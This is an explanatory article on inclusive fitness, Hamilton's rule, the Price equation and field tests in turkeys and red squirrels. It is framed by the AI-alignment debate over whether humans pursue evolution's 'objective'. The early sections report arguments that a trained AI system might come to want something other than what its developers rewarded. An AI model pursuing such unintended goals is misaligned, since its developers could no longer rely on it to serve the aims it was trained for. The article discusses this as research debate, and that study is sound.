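# Inclusive fitness and the question of whether humans are aligned with evolution

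## What natural selection favours, and why people ask whether humans are aligned with it

Inclusive fitness is a measure of reproductive success that evolutionary biologists use to explain why organisms help their relatives. It counts an individual's own offspring, except those it owes to the help of others, plus the extra offspring it causes others to have, weighted by how closely related those others are to it. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced the measure in two 1964 papers on social behaviour. It has since become a common example in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Writers in that field often call it inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) and treat it as the objective for which evolution "trained" humans. They disagree about whether humans pursue that objective, achieve it or have abandoned it.

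### Variation, heredity and unequal reproduction

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help their bearers survive and reproduce become more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out the three principles on which the biologist Richard Lewontin based the theory in 1978. The first is that individuals within a species differ. The second is that these differences are in some way heritable, so offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals. The third is that different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

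Charles Darwin used wolves as one example of natural selection. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and so starve less often. They leave more pups, which tend to have long legs too, and after many generations long legs are common. Scarcity drives this process. Any population, even of slow-breeding elephants, would keep growing if predators, disease and shortages of food and nesting sites did not check it. Because of these checks, only some of the animals that could have bred actually breed.

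Modern biologists describe the same process in terms of genes. A gene can come in alternative versions, called alleles, and each wolf carries two copies of the gene, one from each parent. Suppose that an allele A makes for longer legs than its alternative a. If A makes up a fraction p of all the copies in the population and a makes up the remaining fraction q, then, in the simple model that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, the share of A in the next generation is

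p′ = (w_AA·p² + w_Aa·pq) / (w_AA·p² + 2·w_Aa·pq + w_aa·q²)

Each w is the fitness of wolves with that pair of alleles, meaning how much they contribute to the next generation. The top line represents the copies of A that parents pass on, and the bottom line is the population's average fitness.

An invented example shows what the division does. In a population of 100 wolves, 25 carry AA, 50 carry Aa and 25 carry aa, so A makes up half of the gene copies. In a good year, the three kinds average 2.4, 2.2 and 2.0 surviving pups each. Since every pup has two parents, the next generation numbers 110, and the share of A in it is 52.3%. If a hard winter instead halves every wolf's number of surviving pups, the next generation numbers only 55, but the share of A is still 52.3%.

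A wolf's absolute fitness is the number of descendants it leaves, which the winter cut in half. Its relative fitness is that number divided by the population average. An AA wolf's relative fitness is about 1.09 in both years, and this ratio drives the change in the allele's frequency. Selection can therefore favour an allele just as strongly while the population shrinks, and an allele that most members carry can be disappearing while the population grows rapidly.

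Natural selection can favour a gene that drives its species extinct. In the comments under *Evolution Solved Alignment*, an essay discussed further below, a reader called TekhneMakre imagines a gene whose carriers reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, while each copy in the species makes every member, carrier or not, reproduce slightly less. Selection spreads this gene to the whole species, even if the species then dies out. A gene with the reverse effects, which makes its carriers reproduce slightly less than non-carriers but helps everyone reproduce, disappears. TekhneMakre grants that selection comes closer to favouring larger numbers while a species has room to expand, but this ends once the species has filled its niche.

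Fitness is also harder to define than the wolf example suggests. If the Aa wolves had the most pups, the equation predicts that strong selection would keep both alleles in the population indefinitely. Counting offspring is not always enough either, because a variant that reproduces twice as fast will spread even if it leaves no more offspring per parent than its rival. The encyclopedia takes this example from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Hamilton remarked in 1964 that biology seemed to have no comprehensive definition of fitness, and that this did not appear to worry anyone much.

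### Sterile workers and Hamilton's answer

Sterile insects look like a counterexample to all this. A worker ant that leaves no offspring has a personal fitness of zero, yet ant colonies produce such workers every generation. In *The Origin of Species* (1859, reproduced by Darwin Online), Darwin wrote that the problem had at first seemed to him "insuperable, and actually fatal" to his theory. Sterility itself troubled him less than how widely worker ants differ from fertile males and females, even though a sterile ant cannot pass its traits on. Workers have a differently shaped thorax, no wings, sometimes no eyes, and different instincts.

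Darwin's solution was that selection "may be applied to the family, as well as to the individual". He pointed to cattle breeders who want well-marbled meat. They can see the marbling only after slaughtering the animal, so they breed from its relatives. This works because the relatives carry whatever made the meat good, even though the ox itself has no calves.

Darwin lacked the genetics to make this exact, and his successors took a long time to do so. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, complained that almost all mathematical models of selection left no room for traits that on average harm the individuals that have them. He wrote that if those models were complete, no species would show any social behaviour beyond mating and parental care.

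Hamilton started from parental care. Biologists had never found it puzzling that a parent wears itself out feeding its young, because they measured fitness by the number of adult offspring. A gene that causes such care can spread because each offspring has a one-half chance of carrying a copy of it. But a full sibling has the same one-half chance, and a half-sibling has the same one-quarter chance as a grandchild. Hamilton concluded that there is nothing special about the bond between parent and offspring apart from its closeness and a certain asymmetry. A gene that makes its bearer help a sibling can spread in the same way, provided that the help benefits the sibling enough. Hamilton's rule, as it is now called, states how large the benefit must be.

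Others had come near the idea. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, credits J. B. S. Haldane, who in 1955 had asked whether a trait that leads people to risk their lives for a drowning child could evolve, and R. A. Fisher, who in 1930 had asked how insects came to taste bad. The bad taste does little for an insect that a bird has already bitten, but the bird then avoids that insect's brothers and sisters. Hamilton added a general accounting that covers every degree of kinship at once.

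He then applied it to the social insects. The Conversation's *Origins of altruism* notes that a worker that rears no young of her own can still produce thousands of brothers and sisters. In ants, bees and wasps, a male has only one set of genes, so all his sperm are identical. If a queen mates with a single male, her daughters all receive the same genes from their father. Relatedness measures how much more likely a relative is than a random member of the population to carry one's own alleles. It is three-quarters between these full sisters, but the usual one-half between a mother and her daughter. Other things being equal, a young female therefore passes on more of her genes by raising an extra sister than by raising a daughter.

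Hamilton acknowledged weak points in this last argument. A female's relatedness to her brothers is only one-quarter, so relatedness alone does not favour raising them over sons of her own. If the queen mates with two males that contribute equally, relatedness between sisters falls to one-half and the special advantage disappears. Honeybee queens mate with about eight males, which by his formula lowers it to five-sixteenths. He suggested that colony life, once established, might bring benefits large enough to keep workers working anyway. These problems affect only the explanation of why ants, bees and wasps in particular are so social. The general point, that a gene can spread through the relatives of those it harms, does not depend on sisters being unusually closely related.

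### In what sense selection has an objective

Hamilton wrote that, under his model, each organism "appears to be attempting" to maximise its inclusive fitness, and an individual "will seem to value" its neighbours according to their relatedness. His wording is cautious, and he did not attribute such an aim to animals or to evolution.

Natural selection can reasonably be called an optimiser, meaning a process that searches among alternatives and retains those that do better on some measure. Mutation supplies the alternatives and unequal reproduction sorts them. Enough rounds of this can turn a light-sensitive patch of skin into an eye, which looks as if someone designed it. Darwin's comparison with dog and pigeon breeders captures the sorting but can mislead, because a breeder has some idea of the animal she wants, and nobody in nature plays that role. Long legs spread among wolves because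 long-legged wolves left more pups. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky (2007) contrasts a human theorist, who has to imagine the links between a trait and reproductive success, with selection, which works only through consequences that actually occur. Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, likewise grants that evolution "is not really the sort of entity that can want".

Calling a quantity the objective of selection is therefore shorthand for saying that variants that raise it spread and variants that lower it die out. Such a claim can be false. It is false for the survival of the species, for example, because TekhneMakre's gene spreads while driving the species towards extinction.

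However, the regularity does not always pick out one quantity. A reader commenting on Grace (2023), *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, observes that every gene selection has ever favoured in animals was made of DNA. If people one day replaced their DNA with some other material, one could say that they had failed by the old measure, or that the measure had always been heritable information and they were doing very well. Both readings fit all of past evolution, so which to adopt is partly a choice, and several of the arguments about humans depend on it.

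### Three questions that are easy to run together

Arguments about whether humans are aligned with evolution mix up what selection favoured, what humans achieve and what humans want. The taste for sweet and fatty food shows the difference. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, describes human taste buds as fitted to a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit. In that world, people who liked rich food tended to leave more descendants, so selection favoured that taste. A person in front of a chocolate bar wants the chocolate. Chocolate is now cheap and hunger is rare in many places, and we cannot infer from the craving or its history whether eating the chocolate achieves the evolutionary result of more descendants.

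Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. Population genetics and the conditions of ancestral life bear on what selection favoured. Measuring what humans achieve requires counting, and deciding what to count. What humans want is a question for psychology. Yudkowsky points out that no human being had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the 20th century. People had hunger, lust, curiosity and love of their children, all of which used to go along with reproduction. An agent that cared only about inclusive fitness would eat because it had worked out that reproduction required food, and would give up sweets once it learned they were harmful. Yudkowsky thinks such an agent is possible in principle, but that evolution did not build one because small changes to existing brains could add new rewards far more easily than they could rebuild the whole system around one abstract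 idea.

Whether a creature pursues fitness and whether it achieves it are separate questions. A wolf has no notion of fitness but may leave many pups, while a couple who want nothing more than a large family may be infertile. The term "misalignment" therefore covers two different failures. The product of a selection or training process may pursue something other than what the process selects or trains for, or it may bring about something else, and neither failure implies the other.

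### The dispute

Alignment researchers care about this because, as *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* summarises the argument, evolution is the only process known to have created general intelligence. Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it to score better on some measure. If evolution did roughly the same with inclusive fitness and produced creatures that want other things, a trained AI might also want something other than what its developers rewarded.

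Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold that humans do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness and regularly trade it away for other things they value. Jacob Cannell replies in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that only how well humans score on evolution's measure matters, and that they are an enormous success by any reasonable version of it. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, questions the measure itself. She argues that selection in its broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist, that gene copying is one special case of this, and that humanity may turn out to be very good at existing.

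These claims conflict less than the tone of the debate suggests, because they mainly address different questions among the three. Soares is talking mainly about what humans want, Cannell about what they achieve and Grace about what selection favours. Humans could be indifferent to their genes and still number eight billion. The writers do disagree about what follows for AI and about how to measure evolutionary success. TekhneMakre, for example, rejects Cannell's account of humans as a success, arguing that selection promotes genes by their relative frequency, not their total number.

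That last disagreement is a reason to take things in order. We first need an exact definition of inclusive fitness, since nobody can say how well humans do on a measure they cannot calculate. We then need to show that selection really favours more of it, because otherwise it is the wrong standard to hold anyone to. Next, we need to specify which entity's success we are measuring, because a gene can become less common in a species whose population is growing. We can then assess humans' results and motives separately, and only an assessment made this way can support a conclusion about trained AI systems.

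## How to calculate inclusive fitness

### From one allele to Hamilton's rule

Suppose a rare allele makes its carriers help a sibling. The helper has c fewer surviving offspring, and the sibling has b more. Whether the allele spreads depends on how many copies of it reach the next generation as a result.

A carrier of a rare allele almost always has a single copy, which on average half of its offspring inherit. Losing c offspring therefore removes c/2 copies. The sibling carries the allele too with probability r, and in that case half of its b extra offspring inherit it, so the help adds r × b/2 copies on average. The allele gains more copies than it loses when

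rb > c

This is Hamilton's rule. Since r is one-half between full siblings, the benefit of helping a full sibling must be more than twice the cost. For a half-sibling it must be more than four times the cost, and for a first cousin more than eight times. The rule also applies to harm. In Hamilton's model, an animal takes resources from a full sibling if it can use at least half of what it takes, and from a half-sibling if it can use at least a quarter.

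Haldane's case of the drowning child fits the rule. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *The philosophy of social evolution*, quotes the figures Haldane gave in 1955. The rescuer has one chance in ten of drowning, so c is a tenth of a life and b is one life. If the child is the rescuer's own child or sibling, the rescue saves five copies of the gene for every one lost. The ratio is 2.5 to one for a nephew or grandchild and only slightly above one for a first cousin. For a first cousin's child, more copies are lost than saved. Haldane added that he had twice pulled possibly drowning people out of the water and had no time to do such sums. The rule does not require anyone to do them, because an allele that makes animals help whoever lives nearby can spread if their neighbours are usually relatives.

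Haldane relied on the gene being rare, but the rule holds for common alleles too. Hamilton showed this by dividing the effect of help into two parts. A fraction r of the genes in a relative's extra offspring counts as copies of the helper's own, inherited from recent shared ancestors. The remaining genes are in effect a random draw from the population. If an allele has a frequency of 30% in the population, it also makes up 30% of that draw, so the draw enlarges the gene pool without changing the allele's frequency. This "diluting effect", as Hamilton called it, alters the speed of selection but not its direction, so only the part weighted by r determines whether the allele spreads.

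Hamilton's derivation is approximate because it assumes that the effects of different acts simply add up and that selection is slow. Strong selection changes the odds that two relatives share an allele. The derivation also fails for a new mutation, which an animal's siblings may not carry. Hamilton thought this would be only a slight obstacle to a helping allele, which could overcome it before the mutation had recurred many times.

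### Keeping the accounts

Hamilton's rule applies to a single kind of act, whereas inclusive fitness is calculated for a whole individual by adding two parts. Direct fitness is the individual's number of adult offspring after removing all effects of its social environment, both harmful and helpful. Indirect fitness is the sum of the individual's effects on others' reproduction, each multiplied by its relatedness to the individual affected.

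Suppose an animal has 2 offspring on average, 0.5 of which are due to its sister bringing food to its nest. It also helps its brother, who has 5 offspring but would have had only 2 without that help. The animal's direct fitness is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Its indirect fitness is its relatedness to its brother times his extra offspring, or 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so its inclusive fitness is 3.

Adding the animal's offspring to half of its brother's overstates the animal's inclusive fitness. The sum is 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5, which is 1.5 too high. Of this excess, 1 comes from the 2 offspring that the brother would have had anyway, counted at half value, and 0.5 comes from the offspring that the animal owes to its sister.

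Comparing all three accounts makes the error easier to see. Suppose the sister has 1 offspring of her own and receives no help.

| | Offspring actually produced | Owed to others' help | Extra offspring caused in others | Inclusive fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 3 |
| Brother | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Sister | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 |

Before weighting by relatedness, Hamilton's method credits 4.5 of the family's 8 offspring to the animal, 2 to the brother and 1.5 to the sister. It counts each offspring once, for whoever caused it to exist. The shortcut counts the brother's 2 unaided offspring for him and again for each of his siblings.

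A milder version of the mistake leaves out the brother's unaided offspring but keeps all of the animal's own, giving 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. In *The Strategic Reference Gene*, Fromhage and Jennions (2018) call this the folk definition and say that textbooks and other non-mathematical writing often use it. They credit Grafen's *How not to measure inclusive fitness* (1982) with the objection that it counts the benefit of helping twice, once for the giver and once for the receiver. They still defend it as the quantity that organisms evolve to maximise. Predicting whether an allele will spread is a separate matter, and there the double counting can give the wrong answer.

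Calculating inclusive fitness requires subtracting the offspring an animal had because others helped it. Nobody can directly observe how many it would have had without that help, so researchers have to estimate it. *Kin selection in Columbian ground squirrels* describes a field study that made such an estimate. The researchers had already found that females had higher direct fitness when more close kin lived around them. They subtracted the estimated influence of the social environment from direct fitness, then added indirect fitness.

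Most biologists avoid this work by calculating only rb − c for one trait, which Hamilton called the inclusive fitness effect. This is enough to predict whether the trait will spread, but scoring a person's inclusive fitness requires a total for that individual. Fromhage and Jennions complain that writers regularly confuse the effect with the total.

### Counting the offspring each individual actually has

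Another method leaves every offspring with its parent. Neighbour-modulated fitness is the number of offspring an individual actually produces, including those it owes to help. In the family above, the scores are 2, 5 and 1. Hamilton's 1964 paper starts from this measure, which he wrote as

a• = 1 + δa + e°

Here 1 is a basic unit of reproduction that every individual has, δa is the effect of the individual's own genes on its reproduction, and e° is the sum of its neighbours' effects on it. Calculating e° requires knowing which genes the neighbours are likely to carry. Hamilton found the resulting formulas unwieldy and switched to crediting each effect to the individual that causes it.

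The two methods can give very different scores to one individual. A sterile worker ant has a neighbour-modulated fitness of zero, however much it helps its sisters, but its inclusive fitness may be high. Both methods still give the same answer about whether an allele will spread, as long as the effects of helping are additive, because they count the same births and only group them differently.

For example, suppose that siblings live in pairs and each would have 2 offspring alone. A rare allele makes its carriers give up 1 offspring so that their sibling can have 1.5 more. Hamilton's rule predicts that the allele will decline, since 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, which is less than 1. Counting actual offspring gives the same result. A carrier has 1 offspring left, plus 1.5 more in the half of cases where its sibling is also a carrier, for an average of 1.75. Non-carriers average almost exactly 2, because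 the allele is so rare that almost none of them have a sibling who carries it.

Inclusive fitness is also 1.75, but it is calculated differently. It leaves out the help a carrier receives and adds half of the 1.5 offspring the carrier gives its sibling. The folk definition includes both the help received and the help given, which makes 1 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 2.5. Since 2.5 is more than 2, anyone using the folk definition to compare carriers with non-carriers would conclude that the allele spreads.

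### Relatedness is measured against the population

We can calculate r between relatives from their family tree. At any one gene, full siblings have a one-quarter chance of inheriting the same two copies from their parents, a one-half chance of sharing one copy, and a one-quarter chance of sharing neither. On average, they share 1/4 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2 of their copies. This calculation assumes that the parents are not related to each other.

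The more general definition is statistical. Take many pairs of actors and recipients, and note what fraction of each animal's copies of a gene are the allele in question. The fraction is 0, one-half or 1 for an animal with two copies. Then plot the recipients' fractions against the actors' and fit a straight line. Relatedness is the slope of that line, which statisticians call a regression coefficient. Put another way, it is

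r = (recipient's expected fraction − population average) / (actor's fraction − population average)

Suppose an allele makes up 80% of the copies of its gene in a population, and an actor has two copies of the allele, so the actor's fraction is 100%. A full sibling's expected fraction is 90%, so r = (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. A stranger's expected fraction is 80%, so r = 0, even though most strangers carry the allele.

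Overlooking the population average leads to an error that biologists call Washburn's fallacy. In 1978 the American anthropologist Sherwood Washburn objected that members of a species share nearly all their genes, and that the one-half shared by a parent and child refers only to genes in which the parents differ. On this view, r should be close to 1 between any two people, and selection should favour kindness to everyone.

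Natural selection acts on genetic differences between individuals. If an allele makes up 99% of the copies of a gene in a population, it will also make up, on average, 99% of the copies in a random stranger's offspring. Helping the stranger have more offspring therefore leaves the allele's share unchanged, while the helper has fewer offspring of its own. Genes that are identical in everyone cannot change in frequency, so sharing them is no reason for helping to evolve.

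Many writers reply to Washburn that r counts only copies that two relatives inherited from a recent common ancestor. Richard Dawkins objected in 1979 that this is incomplete, because selection acts in the same way on identical copies with a longer history. He imagined a population in which everyone helps everyone, so that the allele for indiscriminate help does seem to benefit copies of itself. An allele for helping only kin then appears. Its carriers' help goes disproportionately to other carriers, while the indiscriminate helpers benefit both types alike. The kin-helping allele therefore spreads, even though everyone in the original population shared the allele for indiscriminate help.

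Relatedness is negative when the recipient is less likely than average to carry the actor's allele. Suppose a population has five individuals with one copy of the gene each, and only one of them carries a particular allele. The allele's frequency is 20% in the whole population and zero among the other four, so the carrier's relatedness to them is (0 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = −0.25. Harming another individual can then satisfy Hamilton's rule, even if the actor has fewer offspring as a result. If the carrier gives up 1 offspring to deprive another individual of 6, then b is −6 and rb is 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1.

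Hamilton drew this conclusion in 1970, and biologists call such behaviour spite. They have been slower to accept it than they were to accept help between kin, partly because victims may retaliate. The effect also shrinks as the population grows. In a population of 1,000, r is about −0.001 by the same calculation, so a spiteful individual would have to reduce another's offspring by more than 1,000 for each one it gave up.

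Family trees are only one guide to relatedness, r. Hamilton described "viscous" populations, in which animals stay close to their birthplace. Their neighbours tend to be relatives, so even undiscriminating help may reach other carriers of a gene. A single gene may also bring its carriers together without making them similar elsewhere in the genome. An imagined example is the greenbeard gene, which gives its carriers a visible mark, such as a green beard, and makes them help others with the mark. Relatedness at that gene may be high between individuals who are not family. But Fromhage and Jennions point out that a score for a whole organism needs a measure of similarity across its genome, and ancestry is a better guide to that.

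### Courting turkeys and adopting squirrels

Testing Hamilton's rule in the wild requires estimates of r, b and c in the same population. Krakauer (2005), in *Kin selection and cooperative courtship in wild turkeys*, studied why males join a dominant male in displaying to females when only the dominant male breeds.

Krakauer used genetic data to estimate relatedness within these groups, which averaged 0.42, and compared the males' reproductive success with that of males who displayed alone. Solitary males averaged 0.9 offspring, which a helper gave up, and dominant males with help averaged 6.1 more than solitary males. The net benefit of helping was therefore 0.42 × 6.1 − 0.9, or about 1.7, so helpers passed on more copies of their genes than they would have by displaying alone.

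Krakauer compared males in different situations and did not assign helpers at random. Males who attract partners may be stronger to begin with, so part of the 6.1 may not be due to the help. But at that relatedness and cost, helping would still increase a male's inclusive fitness if the true benefit were only 2.2 offspring. Not every male helps. *Readers wildlife photos* (Why Evolution Is True, 2018) suggests that some have no relatives to assist, so displaying alone is their best option.

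Red squirrels offer a different test because they live alone. In social species, adopting an orphan may also benefit the adopter by enlarging its group, and unrelated orphans may seldom be available. *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels* (Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues, 2010) examined 19 years of records from the Yukon in Canada. Of 54,785 recorded behaviours, only 307 were physical encounters between adults, excluding mating and encounters between close family, and all 307 were territorial chases. It found five cases in 2,230 litters in which a female nursed another female's young until weaning.

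Gorrell and colleagues took b to be the orphan's chance of surviving to the following spring in its new litter. To estimate c, they used the relation between litter size and survival across the population to find how much adding the orphan lowered the survival chance of each of the female's own pups. They then multiplied that drop by the number of her own pups and by 0.5, her relatedness to them. They published r and rb − c for each case, and the separate benefits and costs below are calculated from those figures.

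| Female's own pups | r | b | c | rb − c | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.0441 | adopted |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.0882 | adopted |
| 2 (two cases) | 0.125 | 0.28 | 0.035 | 0.0002 | adopted |
| 4 | 0.368 | 0.21 | 0.070 | 0.0079 | adopted |
| 3 (two cases) | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.053 | −0.0217 | not adopted |

All seven cases fit Hamilton's rule, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Two of the adopters had just lost their own litters, so the calculation gave them no cost and any positive relatedness would have satisfied the rule. In two other cases the margin was 0.0002, far too small to distinguish from zero given the uncertainty in the survival estimates. The female with four pups satisfies the rule only with the genetic estimate of relatedness, 0.368, which has a standard error of 0.158. With the minimum of 0.25 from her maternal family tree, rb −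 c would be about −0.017. On the other hand, some of the values of r may be too low, because the researchers could not trace kinship through fathers.

The choice of orphans is stronger evidence. Each adopted pup had between two and four nursing females nearby, only one of them kin, and the related female always adopted it. Gorrell and colleagues calculated a 1.0% probability that this would happen by chance. They also found 29 litters that were not adopted although the mother had died near a possible adopter, and only two of these had kin available. How a female recognises related young is unknown. In earlier experiments, squirrels' own and foster pups grew at the same rate, so the researchers suspect that she knows the orphan's mother as a neighbour.

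By 2014, biologists had published only twelve studies of natural populations that estimated r, b and c or supplied the data to do so. Together with comparisons between social and solitary species, these studies supported the predictions of Hamilton's rule in birds, mammals and insects. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) reports that the rule had still hardly been tested in vertebrates that raise young cooperatively. It also shows that long-tailed tits that feed others' chicks survive less well, so c is above zero.

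*How does altruism evolve?*, from Why Evolution Is True, describes a later review of 89 theoretical models in which costly help evolves. Of these, 46 used Hamilton's framework. The other 43 were presented as relying on some other mechanism, including 17 that were said to give relatedness no role. The reviewers found that relatives interacted in those 43 models too. This agrees with Birch's view that natural selection cannot produce lifelong self-sacrifice unless the benefits go disproportionately to carriers of the same genes.

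How far the rule extends beyond that depends on what b and c stand for. In the version Birch prefers, derived by David Queller in 1992, all three terms are averages over the whole population, and the rule is exact at any given moment. Those averages can change as the allele spreads, so an allele that satisfies the rule today may fail it later. If b and c are the fixed gains and losses from a single act, the rule can fail when one animal's help alters the value of another's, though it may still work well in practice. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* reports an experiment with evolving robots whose genes interacted in ways that broke several of Hamilton's assumptions, yet the predictions of his original rule were accurate throughout. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* argues that field researchers can detect a failure only with statistical methods that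 allow for effects that do not simply add up.

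## Whether selection maximises inclusive fitness

Biologists use inclusive fitness to make two claims. The first is that Hamilton's rule predicts whether an allele for helping will become more common. The second is that, after enough rounds of selection, organisms behave as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness. Theorists call such a quantity a maximand.

The claim about alleles can be true even if the claim about organisms is false. Selection might favour the better of two alleles in every generation and still not produce the best possible organism, because which allele is better can change as one of them spreads. People who say that evolution's objective is inclusive genetic fitness need something close to the claim about organisms to be true.

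### The Price equation

Both sides of the dispute start from an equation that George Price published in 1970. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, writes it as

w̄ Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(w Δp)

Here p is the fraction of an individual's copies of a gene that are the allele in question, and Δp̄ is the change in the population's average p from parents to offspring. An individual's fitness is w, and the average fitness is w̄. The covariance, Cov(w, p), measures selection. It is the average of w × p minus the product of average w and average p, and it is positive when individuals with more copies of the allele have more offspring. The last term, E(w Δp), measures transmission. For each parent, Δp is the allele's share of the gene copies the parent passes on minus its share of the parent's own copies, and E(w Δp) is the average of w × Δp over all parents.

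In the wolf example from the first section, a quarter of the wolves carried AA and averaged 2.4 pups, half carried Aa and averaged 2.2, and a quarter carried aa and averaged 2.0. The average of w × p is 0.25 × 2.4 + 0.5 × 2.2 × 0.5 = 1.15, and the product of the averages is 2.2 × 0.5 = 1.1, so the covariance is 0.05. If Aa wolves pass on both alleles equally often, the transmission term is zero. Dividing 0.05 by the average fitness of 2.2 gives 0.023, so A rises from 50% to 52.3%, as before.

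Now suppose that Aa wolves pass A to only 40% of their pups. Selection favours A as much as before, but the transmission term becomes 0.5 × 2.2 × (−0.1) = −0.11, which outweighs the covariance, so A falls to 47.3%.

Nothing in the equation represents a goal. It follows from rearranging the definitions of its terms, so *Price's equation made clear* describes it as a mathematical identity and not a prediction. It holds whether a population is thriving or dying out, and it still holds if leg length, coat colour or any other measurable trait replaces p. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* notes that researchers outside evolutionary biology also use the equation. But the equation requires matching offspring with their parents, which becomes difficult when lineages merge.

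The equation comes closest to describing a goal when we replace p with fitness. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so selection on its own can raise average fitness but cannot lower it. R. A. Fisher published a version of this result in 1930 as the fundamental theorem of natural selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives it for a model in which each genotype has a fixed fitness. Without mutation, average fitness rises until only the fittest of the original genotypes remain. With mutation, the transmission term can cancel the gain, so the rise is guaranteed only if mutation rates are very low. Social behaviour breaks the assumption of fixed fitness, because an animal's success then depends on what others do.

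Hamilton's rule follows from the Price equation with one further step, which *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* sets out. Suppose that an individual's fitness is a constant, minus c times its own p, plus b times its partner's p. If there is no mutation and inheritance is fair, the Price equation becomes

w̄ Δp̄ = (rb − c) × Var(p)

where r is the regression slope that defines relatedness. The variance of p is positive as long as individuals differ, so the allele spreads if rb > c.

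### When the effects of helping do not add up

That derivation assumes help is worth the same to every recipient. But two animals hunting together may catch prey neither could catch alone, and an animal may gain nothing from a second helper if one is enough.

Suppose that animals live in pairs with a relatedness of 0.4, and that each one either always helps its partner or never does. An animal that helps has 1 fewer offspring, and its partner has 2 more. If both help, each has another 0.25 offspring on top of these effects. Let p now be the share of helpers in the population.

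Because partners are related, helpers tend to be paired with helpers. A helper's partner also helps with probability 0.4 + 0.6p, while a non-helper's partner helps with probability 0.6p. Compared with an animal that neither gives nor receives help, a helper therefore gains, on average,

−1 + 2.25 × (0.4 + 0.6p) = −0.1 + 1.35p

A non-helper gains 2 × 0.6p = 1.2p. The advantage of helping over not helping is −0.1 + 0.15p, which is zero when p is two-thirds. Helping dies out if fewer than two-thirds of the animals help, and spreads to all of them if more than two-thirds do.

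With a fixed benefit of 2 and cost of 1, Hamilton's rule predicts that helping will always decline, because 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which is less than 1. That is wrong for part of this range. Adding the bonus to the benefit gives 0.4 × 2.25 = 0.9, which is still less than 1, so the prediction is the same. No other fixed benefit and cost can be right throughout the range, because rb − c would have the same sign however many animals helped.

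The example also counts against the idea that selection maximises fitness. Animals in a population of helpers have 1.25 more offspring each than animals in a population of non-helpers. Yet if half the population helps at the start, selection eliminates helping and average fitness falls.

### A rule that is always right

One response is to let b and c vary, as they do in the regression version of Hamilton's rule, which Birch prefers. In this version, b and c are the values that make the straight-line formula for fitness fit the actual numbers of offspring as closely as possible. For the pairs above, those values depend on how many animals help.

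| Share of helpers | Fitted c | Fitted b | rb − c |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.93 | 2.07 | −0.10 |
| one-third | 0.89 | 2.11 | −0.05 |
| two-thirds | 0.86 | 2.14 | 0 |
| near 1 | 0.82 | 2.18 | +0.05 |

The sign of rb − c is now correct in every row. But helping is the same in all four populations, and only the numbers describing it differ. A biologist who studied this species when 10% of animals helped would find a cost of about 0.92 and a benefit of about 2.08. If she treated these as fixed, she would wrongly expect helping to decline even in a population where nearly every animal helps.

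This explains how experts could seem to contradict each other about the rule. Van Veelen quotes Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson, who wrote in 2010 that "Hamilton's rule almost never holds". More than a hundred biologists, including Alan Grafen, Andy Gardner and Stuart West, replied in 2011 that inclusive fitness was as general as the genetical theory of natural selection. Those who defend the rule as fully general use the regression version. Critics point to cases with interactions, and some fix the meaning of b and c in advance.

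Benjamin Allen, Nowak and Wilson continued the criticism in 2013 with *Limitations of inclusive fitness*. Nowak, Allen and two colleagues put their objection in the title of a 2017 paper, *The general form of Hamilton's rule makes no predictions and cannot be tested empirically*. The objection has merit against the regression version, since anyone who calculates b and c from the births that occurred already knows which allele spread. Because that version fits every possible set of births, it also cannot show by itself that organisms come to maximise anything.

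Van Veelen uses a simulation to show that the Price equation, being an identity, holds even when the fitted model is wrong. The simulation has 27,500 parents with gene scores between 0 and 1. Their expected number of offspring rises with the square of the score, so the true linear effect is zero. Fitting a straight line gives a linear effect of 0.984, and the Price equation still holds exactly. Adding a squared term to the fit gives 0.040 for the linear effect and 0.944 for the squared effect, close to the true values of 0 and 1.

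Van Veelen's solution is a family of rules, each based on a different model of how behaviour affects fitness. The simplest ignores social effects, and Hamilton's rule adds a benefit from the partner. A rule that David Queller proposed in 1985 adds a bonus for joint action. For the pairs above, it is

0.4 × 2 + (0.4 + 0.6p) × 0.25 > 1

The cost of 1, the benefit of 2 and the bonus of 0.25 now stay the same at every frequency of helping, and only the weight on the bonus changes. A biologist who estimated these three numbers when 10% of animals helped could work out that helping would start to spread once more than two-thirds of them helped.

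All the rules in the family predict the right direction of selection when refitted to each generation. Even the non-social rule does, although it credits a helper with benefits that in fact come from its relatives. Van Veelen therefore argues that always being correct is no reason to prefer Hamilton's version, and that researchers should choose the rule whose costs and benefits stay constant as the population changes, using ordinary statistical tests to see which model fits the data. On this view, field biologists should ask how fitness depends on behaviour in a species, not whether Hamilton's rule holds there. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on the paper, supports this approach but points out that the general rule does not predict the outcome of selection either. The general rule's advantage is that its terms describe the interaction.

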